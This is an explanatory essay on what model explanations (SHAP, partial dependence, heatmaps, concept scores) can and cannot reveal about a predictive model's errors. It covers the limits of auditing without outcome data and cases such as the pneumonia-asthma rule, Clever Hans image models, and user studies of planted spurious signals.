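The hospital's readmission model has the opposite problem. It adds 6 points per admission for every patient, so the individual curves for admissions are all parallel. Their heterogeneity is zero, and REPID would not split them. But dialysis patients' admission counts include routine treatment, and the model often gets these patients wrong because it scores their admissions the same way as everyone else's.

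## Can an explanation show error without outcome data?

Partial dependence plots, SHAP summaries and surrogates describe predictions, not outcomes, so a more detailed plot would not reveal the hospital model's errors on dialysis patients.

### Two worlds with the same explanation

A short proof makes this precise. Let f be the model, X the records of the people it assesses, and y their true outcomes. An explanation of predictions is a calculation on the first two, while error also needs the third:

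explanation = E(f, X)

error in group G = share of people in G for whom f(x) ≠ y

Two hypothetical worlds could have the same model and the same records but different outcomes. In world A, every prediction for group G is correct, so the group's error is 0 percent. In world B, the patients in group G whom the model flagged stay well and the ones it did not flag come back, so the error is 100 percent. Since f and X are the same in both worlds, E(f, X) is the same too, and nobody can work out the group's error from the explanation.

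The proof holds for any explanations, local or global, however many there are. This includes a surrogate with perfect fidelity and even an explainable boosting machine, whose curves are the entire model. Someone who has read every curve can work out exactly what the model will predict, but can't tell from the curves how often those predictions will be right.

Adding an overall performance figure does not separate the two worlds, because errors outside the group can make up the difference. Suppose the model misclassifies 120 of the hospital's 1,000 patients, and G is the 50 dialysis patients:

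| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Identical | Identical |
| Overall error | 12% | 12% |
| Error among the 950 other patients | 12.6% | 7.4% |
| Error among the 50 dialysis patients | 0% | 100% |

World B is unlikely when developers fit a model to real outcomes from many members of a group, because such a model will rarely get all of them wrong. But this reassurance comes from the training outcomes, not from the explanation. It is also weakest for the groups most at risk, such as those with few training cases or unusual records. The proof works equally well with less extreme numbers, such as an error of 12 percent in one world and 36 percent in the other.

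### Explanations that use outcomes

Permutation importance and SAGE are exceptions, because they measure the model's error. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, the formula for SAGE starts from a quantity that includes the true outcome:

v(S) = constant − average loss(prediction using only the features in S, true outcome)

Changing the outcomes therefore changes the explanation. But analysts normally average these scores over everyone, which makes a group's error hard to recover.

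Suppose group G is 5 percent of the population, and the model's predictions for its members depend on a single yes-or-no feature that half of all people have. Shuffling that feature changes half of the group's predictions. In world A, this raises the group's error from 0 to 50 percent. In world B, it lowers the error from 100 to 50 percent, so the feature's importance within the group is −50 points. If its importance for everyone else is 10 points, the overall scores are:

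world A: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 50 = 12

world B: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7

The two worlds now have different explanations, but an approver sees only one. The score would also be 7 if the model were perfect for the group and the feature were worth about 4.7 points for everyone else.

An analyst can avoid the averaging by computing the scores for dialysis patients alone. This is possible because a SAGE value is the average of one value per person, as Covert and colleagues show. A negative value for admissions would mean that the admission count makes the predictions for these patients worse, which is useful because it points to the cause of the failure. However, an analyst who can do this already has the outcomes and a list of dialysis patients, and could find the 36 percent error rate by counting errors.

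Loss-based explanations can locate a fault. Covert and colleagues tested a model on data about a Portuguese bank's marketing calls in which one feature was wrongly coded. Shifting every month by one lowered the SAGE value for month well below its value in the correct data. Recording the length of calls in the wrong unit also produced a visible change. But these faults affected the whole test set, which makes them much easier to see than a fault affecting 5 percent of people.

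### Expert knowledge and reliance on group attributes

An expert can sometimes rule out one of the two worlds without collecting new data. A nurse who knows how clerks record dialysis could see "6 points per admission" and conclude that the model overrates stable dialysis patients. Doctors have caught errors in medical models this way.

The nurse is still relying on outcomes that people observed in the past. This kind of knowledge usually reveals the direction of an error but not its size, so the nurse could not say whether the model is wrong for 15 percent of dialysis patients or 36 percent. It also helps only if the pattern looks wrong to the reader. Six points per admission is reasonable for most patients, and a reader who did not know about the clerks would probably accept it.

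Approvers can also check whether a model relies on a group attribute such as race or sex. If it does, that is a good reason to compare its errors between groups, but reliance and unequal error can each occur without the other.

Suppose men have a certain illness if the level of a substance in their blood is below 13, and women have it if the level is below 12. A model that uses these limits makes no errors for either sex, even though it relies on sex. Changing the sex on a record changes the prediction for anyone whose level is between 12 and 13.

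Now suppose the developers remove sex from the model and flag everyone below 13. The new model wrongly flags every healthy woman between 12 and 13. If 20 percent of healthy women are in that range, the false positive rate is 20 percent for women and zero for men. An approver who looked only for reliance on sex would question the first model and pass the second.

### Auditing with explanations

Without outcome data, outsiders can at least check whether a model relies on a particular feature, and some explanations make this much faster. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who wants to know whether a company's secret model is sensitive to a feature such as home postcode, which might stand in for race. The auditor sends the company a record, receives the model's prediction and a local explanation, then chooses another record, and continues until there is enough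 evidence to answer yes or no.

The model is sensitive to the feature if two records that differ only in that feature can get different predictions. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of such records. If the feature matters for 1 percent of pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Yadav and colleagues compare this with three types of explanation:

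| Model | Explanation | Queries in the worst case | Queries in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Counterfactual | 1 | Not tested |
| Linear classifier | Anchor | About as many as without explanations | Less than half as many on income data |
| Decision tree | Decision path | Proportional to the size of the tree | 2 to 54 on average, compared with 9 to 905 for random testing |

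The hospital's model is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. A counterfactual explanation for a record is the most similar record that would get the opposite prediction. For a linear classifier, the smallest change that reaches the threshold changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so a single counterfactual shows which features the model uses.

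For example, a 60-year-old with one admission and no diabetes scores 16. If features could take any value, the nearest record with a score of 25 would have an age 0.03 years higher, 1.04 more admissions and a diabetes value 0.69 higher. All three values change, so the model uses all three features.

An anchor is a range of feature values within which the model's prediction always or nearly always stays the same. Anchors do not help in the worst case, because a truthful anchor can cover only records whose predictions the auditor could already work out. A decision path lists the tests that a decision tree applied to one record. In the worst case, the auditor has to explore the whole tree, but that was far from typical. For an income model with 1,158 nodes (tests and end points), the auditor needed an average of 10 queries, compared with 160 for random testing.

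These results concern local explanations and sensitivity to one feature, and they do not carry over to subgroup error. Yadav and colleagues consider only "testable" properties, which must be the same for any two models that make identical predictions. A group's error is not testable in this sense unless the auditor knows the outcomes, because the same model can have an error of 0 percent in world A and 100 percent in world B. The auditor also could not ask about sensitivity to dialysis, because dialysis is not one of the model's features.

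The method also assumes that the company answers honestly. If the company uses a substitute model to answer every query, the auditor cannot tell. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can try to verify them, but for anchors this can take more queries than ignoring the explanations and testing random pairs.

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) reach a similar conclusion about explanations of a model's behaviour near a single case. An auditor who sees only a sample of cases needs several from the region an explanation describes in order to check it. In models with many features, these regions are often tiny. If a region covers one person in a million, an auditor would need about two million records to find two people in it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors in such settings need more access to the model.

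### How much an explanation reveals about the model

The two-worlds argument assumes that the approver knows exactly how the model behaves. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that this can assume too much. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other people that was still possible given only the prediction being explained.

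They prove that SHAP values are not informative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth, or for additive models built from such trees. A sufficiently complex model can match one person's SHAP values by adjusting its behaviour in tiny regions, and still make any predictions for a given sample of other people. SHAP values become informative if the user knows that the tree's depth is limited.

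Adding more SHAP explanations does not solve the problem, because the proof also holds for any finite number of them. Günther and colleagues point out that people try to understand whole models by averaging these explanations. An average cannot contain more information than the values averaged, so a chart of mean absolute SHAP values has the same weakness.

A counterfactual is an exception if it is guaranteed to be the nearest record with a different prediction, because every closer record must then get the original prediction. Practical software usually searches for a close record without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. The single query in *XAudit* works because the counterfactual is the nearest such record and the auditor knows the model is linear.

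The theorem concerns only what a user can conclude with certainty. A user may still be able to learn what a model probably does, but Günther and colleagues leave that question to future work. They also consider explanations useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little damage. The theorem does not cover partial dependence plots or global surrogates. It gives reason to distrust a SHAP chart as proof of how a complex model treats a group, but users can still look for problems with such charts.

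### How many outcomes are enough?

Outcome data can be slow or expensive to collect. A hospital may have to wait months to see which patients return, or pay specialists to label images. But it may not need many outcomes to evaluate its models. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that combines a few cases with known outcomes and many without. The method needs scores from several models that predict the same thing. It estimates how likely each outcome is for each combination of scores, then uses those probabilities to fill in the missing outcomes.

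Shanmugam and colleagues tested the method on hospital records from Boston, 20 with known outcomes and 1,000 without. Compared with using the 20 known outcomes alone, the method reduced the error in estimates of subgroup performance by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age.

For subgroups, though, the method fills in outcomes using probabilities estimated from the whole population, so it assumes that people with the same scores have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. This assumption does not hold for the dialysis patients. Of all the patients the hospital's model flags, 69 percent come back, but only 33 percent of the flagged dialysis patients do. A simplified version of the method, using one model and only its yes-or-no predictions, would estimate the error for dialysis patients at about 18 percent, half the true figure. The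 full method could do better if one of the other models scored these patients differently.

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating a model's accuracy on a new population with no known outcomes is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible model for that population. Any method that seems to do it relies on an assumption about how the new population differs from the original one.

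### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Outcome data can also mislead. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for an extra-care programme. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the model predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year. The model did not use race as an input.

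The team obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with their later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. Patients in the top 3 percent of scores automatically qualified for consideration. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. In a simulation, the team replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

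An evaluator could have compared the model's results by race and still missed this. The obvious check is whether Black and White patients with the same score went on to have the same costs, and they roughly did:

| Patients | Later costs, Black patients | Later costs, White patients |
|---|---|---|
| At the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| In the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but equal costs did not mean equal need. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to getting care and differences in how doctors treat Black patients contribute to the gap. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health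 Research* (2026) argues that a conventional evaluation would have accepted cost as a reliable measure and cleared the model.

To test whether the choice of outcome was responsible, the team trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race. Each predicted a different outcome:

| Outcome predicted | Black patients in the top 3 percent of scores |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
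| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The original model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients. Working with the team, the manufacturer replaced cost with a measure that combined cost and health, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

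A count of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of need too, because it includes only diagnosed conditions. If Black patients are less likely to get a diagnosis, the true gap is larger than the study found. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which depend less on doctors' judgement, also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

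## When have explanations exposed a dangerous pattern in time?

An explanation of a model's predictions can show readers a pattern they know to be wrong, though it cannot show how often the model is wrong. The best-known case comes from pneumonia care, where tests on past patients would not have revealed the pattern.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

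The project was also testing a less accurate method that produces readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), the researchers asked the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and these patients probably also sought help sooner. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

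The rule was therefore accurate about past patients, but it was dangerous to follow because a hospital might have sent new patients with asthma home without the care that had kept earlier patients with asthma alive.

Held-out data could not reveal the danger, because the asthma patients in the test set had received the same intensive care. Suppose 11 percent of all patients died but only 5 percent of those with asthma. A model that gave asthma patients a 5 percent risk would match their death rate in the test data. It would pass even an evaluation broken down by asthma status, while a safer model that gave them a 20 percent risk would score much worse. The hospital needed to know how many asthma patients would die without intensive care, which its records could not show. The doctors could roughly estimate this from their medical knowledge, and the readable rule prompted someone to ask them.

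The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. Nobody had seen the asthma pattern in them, but the team was confident that the networks had learned it from the same data. The team could have fixed that problem, for example by retraining without asthma patients, but it was more worried about similar patterns it didn't know about. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment, so a network might rate them as low-risk. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but the researchers could correct this by changing a single weight.

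### Editing the model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. The model had a term for each of 46 features and for 10 pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. People could read every term as a graph, and the asthma graph showed a lower risk for patients with asthma than for those without.

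The points from the graphs add up to a total score, which this formula converts into a probability:

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−total score))

Suppose a patient's other features add up to −1.5, which corresponds to a risk of 18 percent. If asthma contributes −0.5, the total is −2 and the risk falls to 12 percent. An editor can delete the asthma term, which returns the risk to 18 percent, or redraw the graph so that asthma adds points. If it adds 0.5, the risk becomes 27 percent. Neither edit changes the other 55 terms. The editor knows from medicine which way to move the graph, but can't estimate well from the data how far to move it.

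Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the data before training does not solve the problem. The model would probably still learn part of the pattern from related features, such as wheezing, and the pattern would then be harder to see.

The graphs also revealed patterns that the project had missed. Patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain had lower predicted risks and, according to Caruana's later account, so did patients with heart disease. Early and aggressive care would explain these patterns too, although the 2015 paper recommends investigating them before editing them. Caruana believes that the old neural networks had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. The rule-based model contained no rules about either, so it had shown the team only some of the patterns that other models could learn from the data.

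Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on how an organisation uses the model. An insurer forecasting deaths under normal care should keep the asthma term, because it makes the forecast more accurate. An approver therefore has to know what decision the score will inform.

Models built to be readable can also have too many terms to read. The same paper presents a model of 30-day readmission with 4,456 terms, and describes it by showing the six most important terms for each of three patients. In that model, a few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it, and many patients with that many visits were on dialysis. A curve can expose a small group in this way if hardly anyone outside the group has the same feature values and the curve is free to bend there. The imaginary hospital's model uses a straight line for admissions, so that term can't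 expose a group this way.

### A copyright tag that meant "horse"

A photograph has no named features such as asthma, so analysts usually explain image models one picture at a time. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models that recognise objects in photographs, a neural network and a model that used an older technique, the Fisher vector. They were almost equally good at finding horses on a standard test, scoring 81.6 and 80.5 percent.

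The team explained individual predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model and divides its output among the pixels. This produces a heatmap of the pixels that contributed most. For the neural network, these pixels showed the horse and its rider. For the Fisher vector model, many were in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag.

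To check that the tag mattered, the researchers erased it from a horse picture, and the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, and the model classified the car as a horse. The test score had not revealed this because the test pictures had the same tags as the training pictures. Researchers call this reliance on a spurious signal the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

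People first noticed the tag by looking at single heatmaps, which takes too long for a large collection. The team therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, which groups local explanations automatically:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of one type of object, such as horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same size, for example 20 by 20 squares.
3. Link each heatmap to the handful of others that it most resembles.
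4. Use the links to find groups of similar heatmaps and estimate how many groups there are.
5. Look at examples from each group and judge whether the model is using a sensible strategy.

The fourth step relies on a result from graph theory. In its simplest form, the analyst calculates

L = D − W

where W records which heatmaps are linked and D records how many links each one has. The number of eigenvalues of L that equal zero is the number of completely separate groups. Real groups overlap a little, so the analyst looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump.

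For the Fisher vector model, the method found four strategies for recognising horses. One used the horse and rider, one used hurdles and other riding equipment, and two used the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. Grouping the photographs themselves did not separate the tagged ones.

The researchers already knew about the tag, so finding it again was an easy test. The neural network's heatmaps of aeroplanes gave a more impressive result. The team had padded the edges of the pictures to make them square, and in aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue. The network was using the padding to recognise aeroplanes, and changing it strongly affected the output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 types of object by hand.

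An average heatmap can reveal some faults of this kind. The average for horses highlighted the lower left corner because the tag was always in roughly the same place. The average for ships highlights only the centre of the picture, while individual heatmaps highlight sails, a bow or a wheelhouse. A spurious signal whose position varied from image to image would probably disappear from the average too.

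### Rare effects and failing features

Lundberg and colleagues plotted every SHAP value behind a ranking of features to show what the ranking leaves out. Their mortality model used 79 features and data on 14,407 people. In the plot, each feature has a row with one dot per person, and dots further to the right mean a larger increase in predicted risk. Many medical tests, including some low in the ranking, had a long tail of dots to the right, from a few people whose abnormal results sharply raised their predicted risk. These rare effects may have been correct, since a very abnormal result can be a sign of serious illness.

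The same paper also applied SHAP to a model's errors, in order to monitor it after launch. The model predicted how long operations would take, using 2,185 features. For each operation, the team split the error among the features:

error on one operation = average error + sum of the features' contributions

A negative contribution means the feature improved the prediction. The researchers deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap did not visibly change the model's overall error, but it abruptly changed the contribution of one room's feature.

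The method also revealed two real problems that nobody had noticed. One was the temporary fault in the records system. The other was with the feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It improved the predictions at first but eventually made them worse, after new technology and staffing changed how long the treatment took.

These results support using explanations to monitor a deployed model more than to approve one before launch, because the faults appeared after the simulated launch. The researchers also used old records, so they did not prevent any errors in the hospital.

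### Recent audits of larger models

Newer studies apply similar methods to foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A flaw in one of these models can spread to everything built on it. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a statement from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, calls foundation models a "single point of failure".

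In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, by using it to build a classifier that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The images came from two collections, an older one with no COVID-19 cases and a newer, more varied one with all the cases. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over people with and without the disease, was 88.6 percent. It made no mistakes on the older collection, but in the newer one it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 images from people without COVID-19, or 40 percent. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent.

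To find the cause, the team used a method that explains why a model treats two images as similar by linking the parts of one image to the parts of the other that contribute most to the similarity. In pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the method linked text printed on the images. It did not require knowing which collection an image came from, so it could have raised suspicion even without that information. But the 40 percent figure came from counting errors separately for each collection.

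PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP, a widely used general image model. In a test by Kauffmann and colleagues, CLIP distinguished types of truck with 85.0 percent accuracy, which fell to 80.5 percent when they added a logo to every picture. After they removed the parts of the network that responded most to text, accuracy on the pictures with logos rose to 85.0 percent.

They also found a hidden weakness in a simple model that detects manufacturing defects. Explanations showed that it relied on very fine image detail, including irrelevant background detail. When the team switched to better software for shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such detail, the share of defects that the model missed rose from 4 to 26 percent. Blurring the images first restored its performance. The explanation pointed to a risk that the original test data could not show, although the deployment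 was again simulated.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, try to describe an entire network. For each neuron, a small computing unit inside the network, their software collects about 30 image fragments that activate it most strongly. A second AI model, which can compare images with text, then measures how well these fragments match a written description:

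match = similarity to the description − similarity to an empty description

An auditor writes one list of valid concepts and another of spurious ones. For an image model's category "ox", curved horns would be valid and palm trees spurious. The software flags important neurons that match neither list for the auditor to inspect. It judges a neuron's importance by the highest value across the test images rather than the average, which should help keep rare effects visible.

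The audited model, a standard image classifier, associated oxen with palm trees, carts and Indian people. To test whether this affected its predictions, the team generated pictures that contained these things but no ox. Pictures with only one of them rarely confused the model, but when a picture combined all three, "ox" was among the model's top five predictions more than half the time. The team checked 26 other categories and found that the model relied on spurious or background features in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver".

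This is good evidence that spurious signals are common in such models, but it does not show how many real photographs the model gets wrong because of them. In work closer to practical use, Pahde et al. (2025, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*) found and reduced reliance on data artefacts, some of them planted, in models trained on four medical datasets.

### Conditions for success

| Pattern | Explanation that revealed it | Found before use? |
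|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the risk of death | Global: a rule, and later a graph | Yes, before a planned clinical trial |
| A copyright tag means "horse" | Individual heatmaps, later grouped | Research model, but others had used the pictures for years |
| Blue padding means "aeroplane" | Individual heatmaps, grouped | Research model |
| Hospital features stop working | Attributions of individual errors, averaged over time | No, after a simulated launch |
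| Text makes X-rays look similar | Explanations of pairs of images | After the foundation model's release |
| Palm trees suggest "ox" | Global: descriptions of the neurons | After the model's release |

The asthma case is the only one in which a global explanation helped keep a dangerous model from being used on real people. The explanation showed asthma by name, and the doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The image cases also depended on a visible clue and a reader who could recognise it as irrelevant, but the reader needed no expertise, since anyone can see that a copyright tag is not part of a horse. The imaginary hospital's failure on dialysis patients is harder to catch this way, because dialysis would not appear in any explanation of its model.

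Follow-up checks also showed that each suspected pattern changed the model's output. These checks involved erasing the tag, adding logos and generating pictures without oxen. Without such a check, a suspicious heatmap is only a reason to investigate.

Published cases are poor evidence of how often explanations expose dangerous patterns. Suppose reviewers read explanations of 1,000 models that each contain such a pattern, and notice it in 20. Researchers might publish those 20 cases, but nobody would know about the other 980. Some successes also go unreported, because a company that corrects a model has little reason to write a paper about it.

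*Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* notes that researchers have often identified Clever Hans effects after the fact. In its example, a group of models seemed to have learned how drugs bind to proteins, but later checks, including explanations, showed that their predictions depended largely on memorised drug molecules.

Even in the successful cases, people reading the explanations missed some defects. The pneumonia team read its model's rules without learning about chest pain, and the image researchers looked through heatmaps without noticing the blue padding. Both teams discovered what they had missed only because they later tried another method. Researchers can measure how often readers miss a defect only if they know about it in advance, as they did when they swapped the operating rooms.

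## Do explanations help people spot a defect nobody told them about?

Researchers can measure how often people miss a defect by planting one in a model and asking participants to judge the model from its explanations. The planted defect is usually reliance on a spurious signal, which makes the model fail on the subgroup of people for whom the signal doesn't match the truth.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, half from patients with pneumonia and half from healthy people. A scanner's mark appears on 450 of the pneumonia images and 50 of the healthy ones, and a model flags every image with the mark. The model is right about 900 images, or 90 percent, but it misses all 50 pneumonia patients without the mark and wrongly flags all 50 healthy people with it.

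An analyst who suspects the mark can check for this directly. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for spurious signals in models that classify text, uses cases that have the cue but not the label that usually goes with it. For the X-rays, the comparison would be:

share flagged among healthy people with the mark = 100%

share flagged among people without the mark = 0%

The check requires true labels, a suspected cue and some cases that break the pattern. If the mark had appeared on every pneumonia image and no others, the model would have scored 100 percent and the analyst would have had no cases that broke the pattern. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) warns that held-out data can hide a signal this way until the correlation breaks after deployment. Explanations may be most useful here, because they might reveal the mark when no performance figure can.

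### Three planted signals

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations warn people of a defect nobody told them about. They trained neural networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands, to grade arthritis in knees and to identify dog breeds. In each task, they altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag, adding vertical stripes or blurring the background. For the hand X-rays, they altered the images of children who had not reached puberty.

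To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they took images without it that the model had placed in other classes, and added it:

spurious score = share of these images that switch to the altered class

They counted a model as defective if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The planted defects were therefore extreme. A model that switched its prediction on 40 percent of images could do a lot of harm but would have been in neither group.

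The study covered three types of explanation:

| Explanation | What the user sees | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A heatmap of the pixels behind one prediction | Local |
| Training-point ranking | The training images that most influenced one prediction | Local |
| Concept activation | How strongly a class depends on a concept that the user chooses | Global, for one class |

For concept activation, the user collects images that show the concept, such as a hospital tag. The software finds the direction in the network's internal activity that distinguishes these images from others, then measures whether moving in that direction raises the class score. For the hand images, the team tested the planted signals and parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist and finger joints.

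They judged heatmaps with a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, and scores above 0.75 indicate high similarity. These are the results for the simplest type of heatmap on the hand X-rays:

| Heatmaps compared | Meaning of a high score | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective model on altered images, and an ideal heatmap that shows only the signal | The method finds a known signal | 0.65 | 0.21 |
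| Defective and normal models on unaltered images | The user gets no warning if the signal is absent | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Defective and normal models on altered images | The user may suspect a normal model | 0.51 | 0.48 |

When the tag was in the picture, the defective model's heatmap mostly highlighted it. But the heatmap of the normal model, which did not rely on the tag, also resembled the ideal one, with a score of 0.56. So a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a defect without a follow-up check like the one on the horse pictures.

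The comparison on unaltered images is harder to interpret. A score of 0.37 means the two heatmaps were only weakly similar, so the defect may have left some trace. But an approver usually has no normal version of the model to compare against. With guided backpropagation, another type of heatmap, the score was 0.75, so even a side-by-side comparison would have revealed little.

Concept activation detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, but had trouble with the blur. When the team tested only parts of the hand, the defective and normal models did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so a user who never thought to test for hospital tags would have had no warning. The team also tried software that cuts images into pieces and proposes concepts automatically. It isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the images tested and was ineffective for the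 stripes and the blur.

Training-point rankings had a similar weakness. When the user chose a tagged image, more tagged training images appeared near the top of a defective model's ranking, but a user who chose an untagged image would have missed that clue. Defective models could also score better than normal ones on a common quality check for these rankings, which counts how many of the top training images belong to the right class.

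### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed models. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

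| Participants saw | Normal model, uninformed | Defective model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Defective model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Uninformed participants gave defective models a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types of explanation. The drop was statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so explanations lowered people's confidence without leading them to reject the model. With training images as the explanation, the normal model's rating also fell to 3, which suggests that these participants became more doubtful in general.

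Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for uninformed participants. This conclusion is slightly too harsh, because people who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave the normal model a median rating one point higher than the defective one. An organisation that averaged many reviewers' ratings might benefit from that difference, but a single approver probably would not.

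Only informed participants who saw concept scores gave the defective model a median rating as low as 2. Informed participants who saw only predictions still gave it a 4, so a warning alone did not help. Concept scores, the one global method, therefore worked best, but only for people who knew what kind of problem to look for. Someone who already suspects a particular tag can test for it more directly by calculating the spurious score.

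The study covered only image models. For models that use patient records, a global explanation can list features by name, as in the asthma case, and that list can prompt the reader to notice a defect. Heatmaps and concept scores don't provide such a list.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in a reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, that the similarity measures are flawed and that explanations contain more information about unknown signals than people notice.

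The first argument is convincing. It rests on a test of two invented heatmap methods, a perfect one that always highlighted the signal when the model relied on it and a useless one that produced random noise. In the comparison on unaltered images, the perfect method scored 0.991 and the useless one 0.996. A measure that barely distinguishes the two is poor evidence that explanations fail. However, the ratings from the 200 participants do not depend on that measure.

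To test the second argument, Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reader with a classifier. They used simple computer-generated pictures of shapes and planted a small square, a stripe or random noise. For each signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 models of each kind and then had to sort explanations of the remaining 60 models. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Its accuracy ranged as follows across the three signals:

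| Explanation | Flat shapes | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The classifier often succeeded even when the explained picture lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class. With heatmaps of 3D shapes, it was right on at least 98 percent of such pictures, although the heatmaps had no obvious clue that a person could have used.

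This is good evidence that explanations can contain traces of a defect that people miss, but it offers little help to an approver. The classifier had 70 correctly labelled examples of models with the same defect, while an approver has one model and does not know what is wrong with it. Anyone who could build 70 copies with a known defect could test for that defect directly. The experiment also does not show whether a classifier trained on squares would detect a model that relies on stripes.

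Newer software tries to find unknown signals without such examples. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* splits a model's internal activity into concepts and searches for suspicious ones using held-out data with no group labels. On two image collections, suppressing the concepts it found substantially improved accuracy for the worst-performing group. These collections are popular tests because researchers already know their spurious signals, which makes them easier than deciding whether to approve a real model.

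### The hope that explanations make models fairer

*Beyond XAI* (2023) cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that covered explainability also discussed fairness. It also reports that numerous critics say many explanation methods lack functions essential for detecting bias.

One criticism is that people use explanations mainly to check whether a model relies on race or sex, even though a model that ignores both can still be unfair, as in the blood-test example. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* makes the stronger claim that explanations produced after training, by someone who can see only a model's inputs and outputs, cannot reliably certify that the model is fair.

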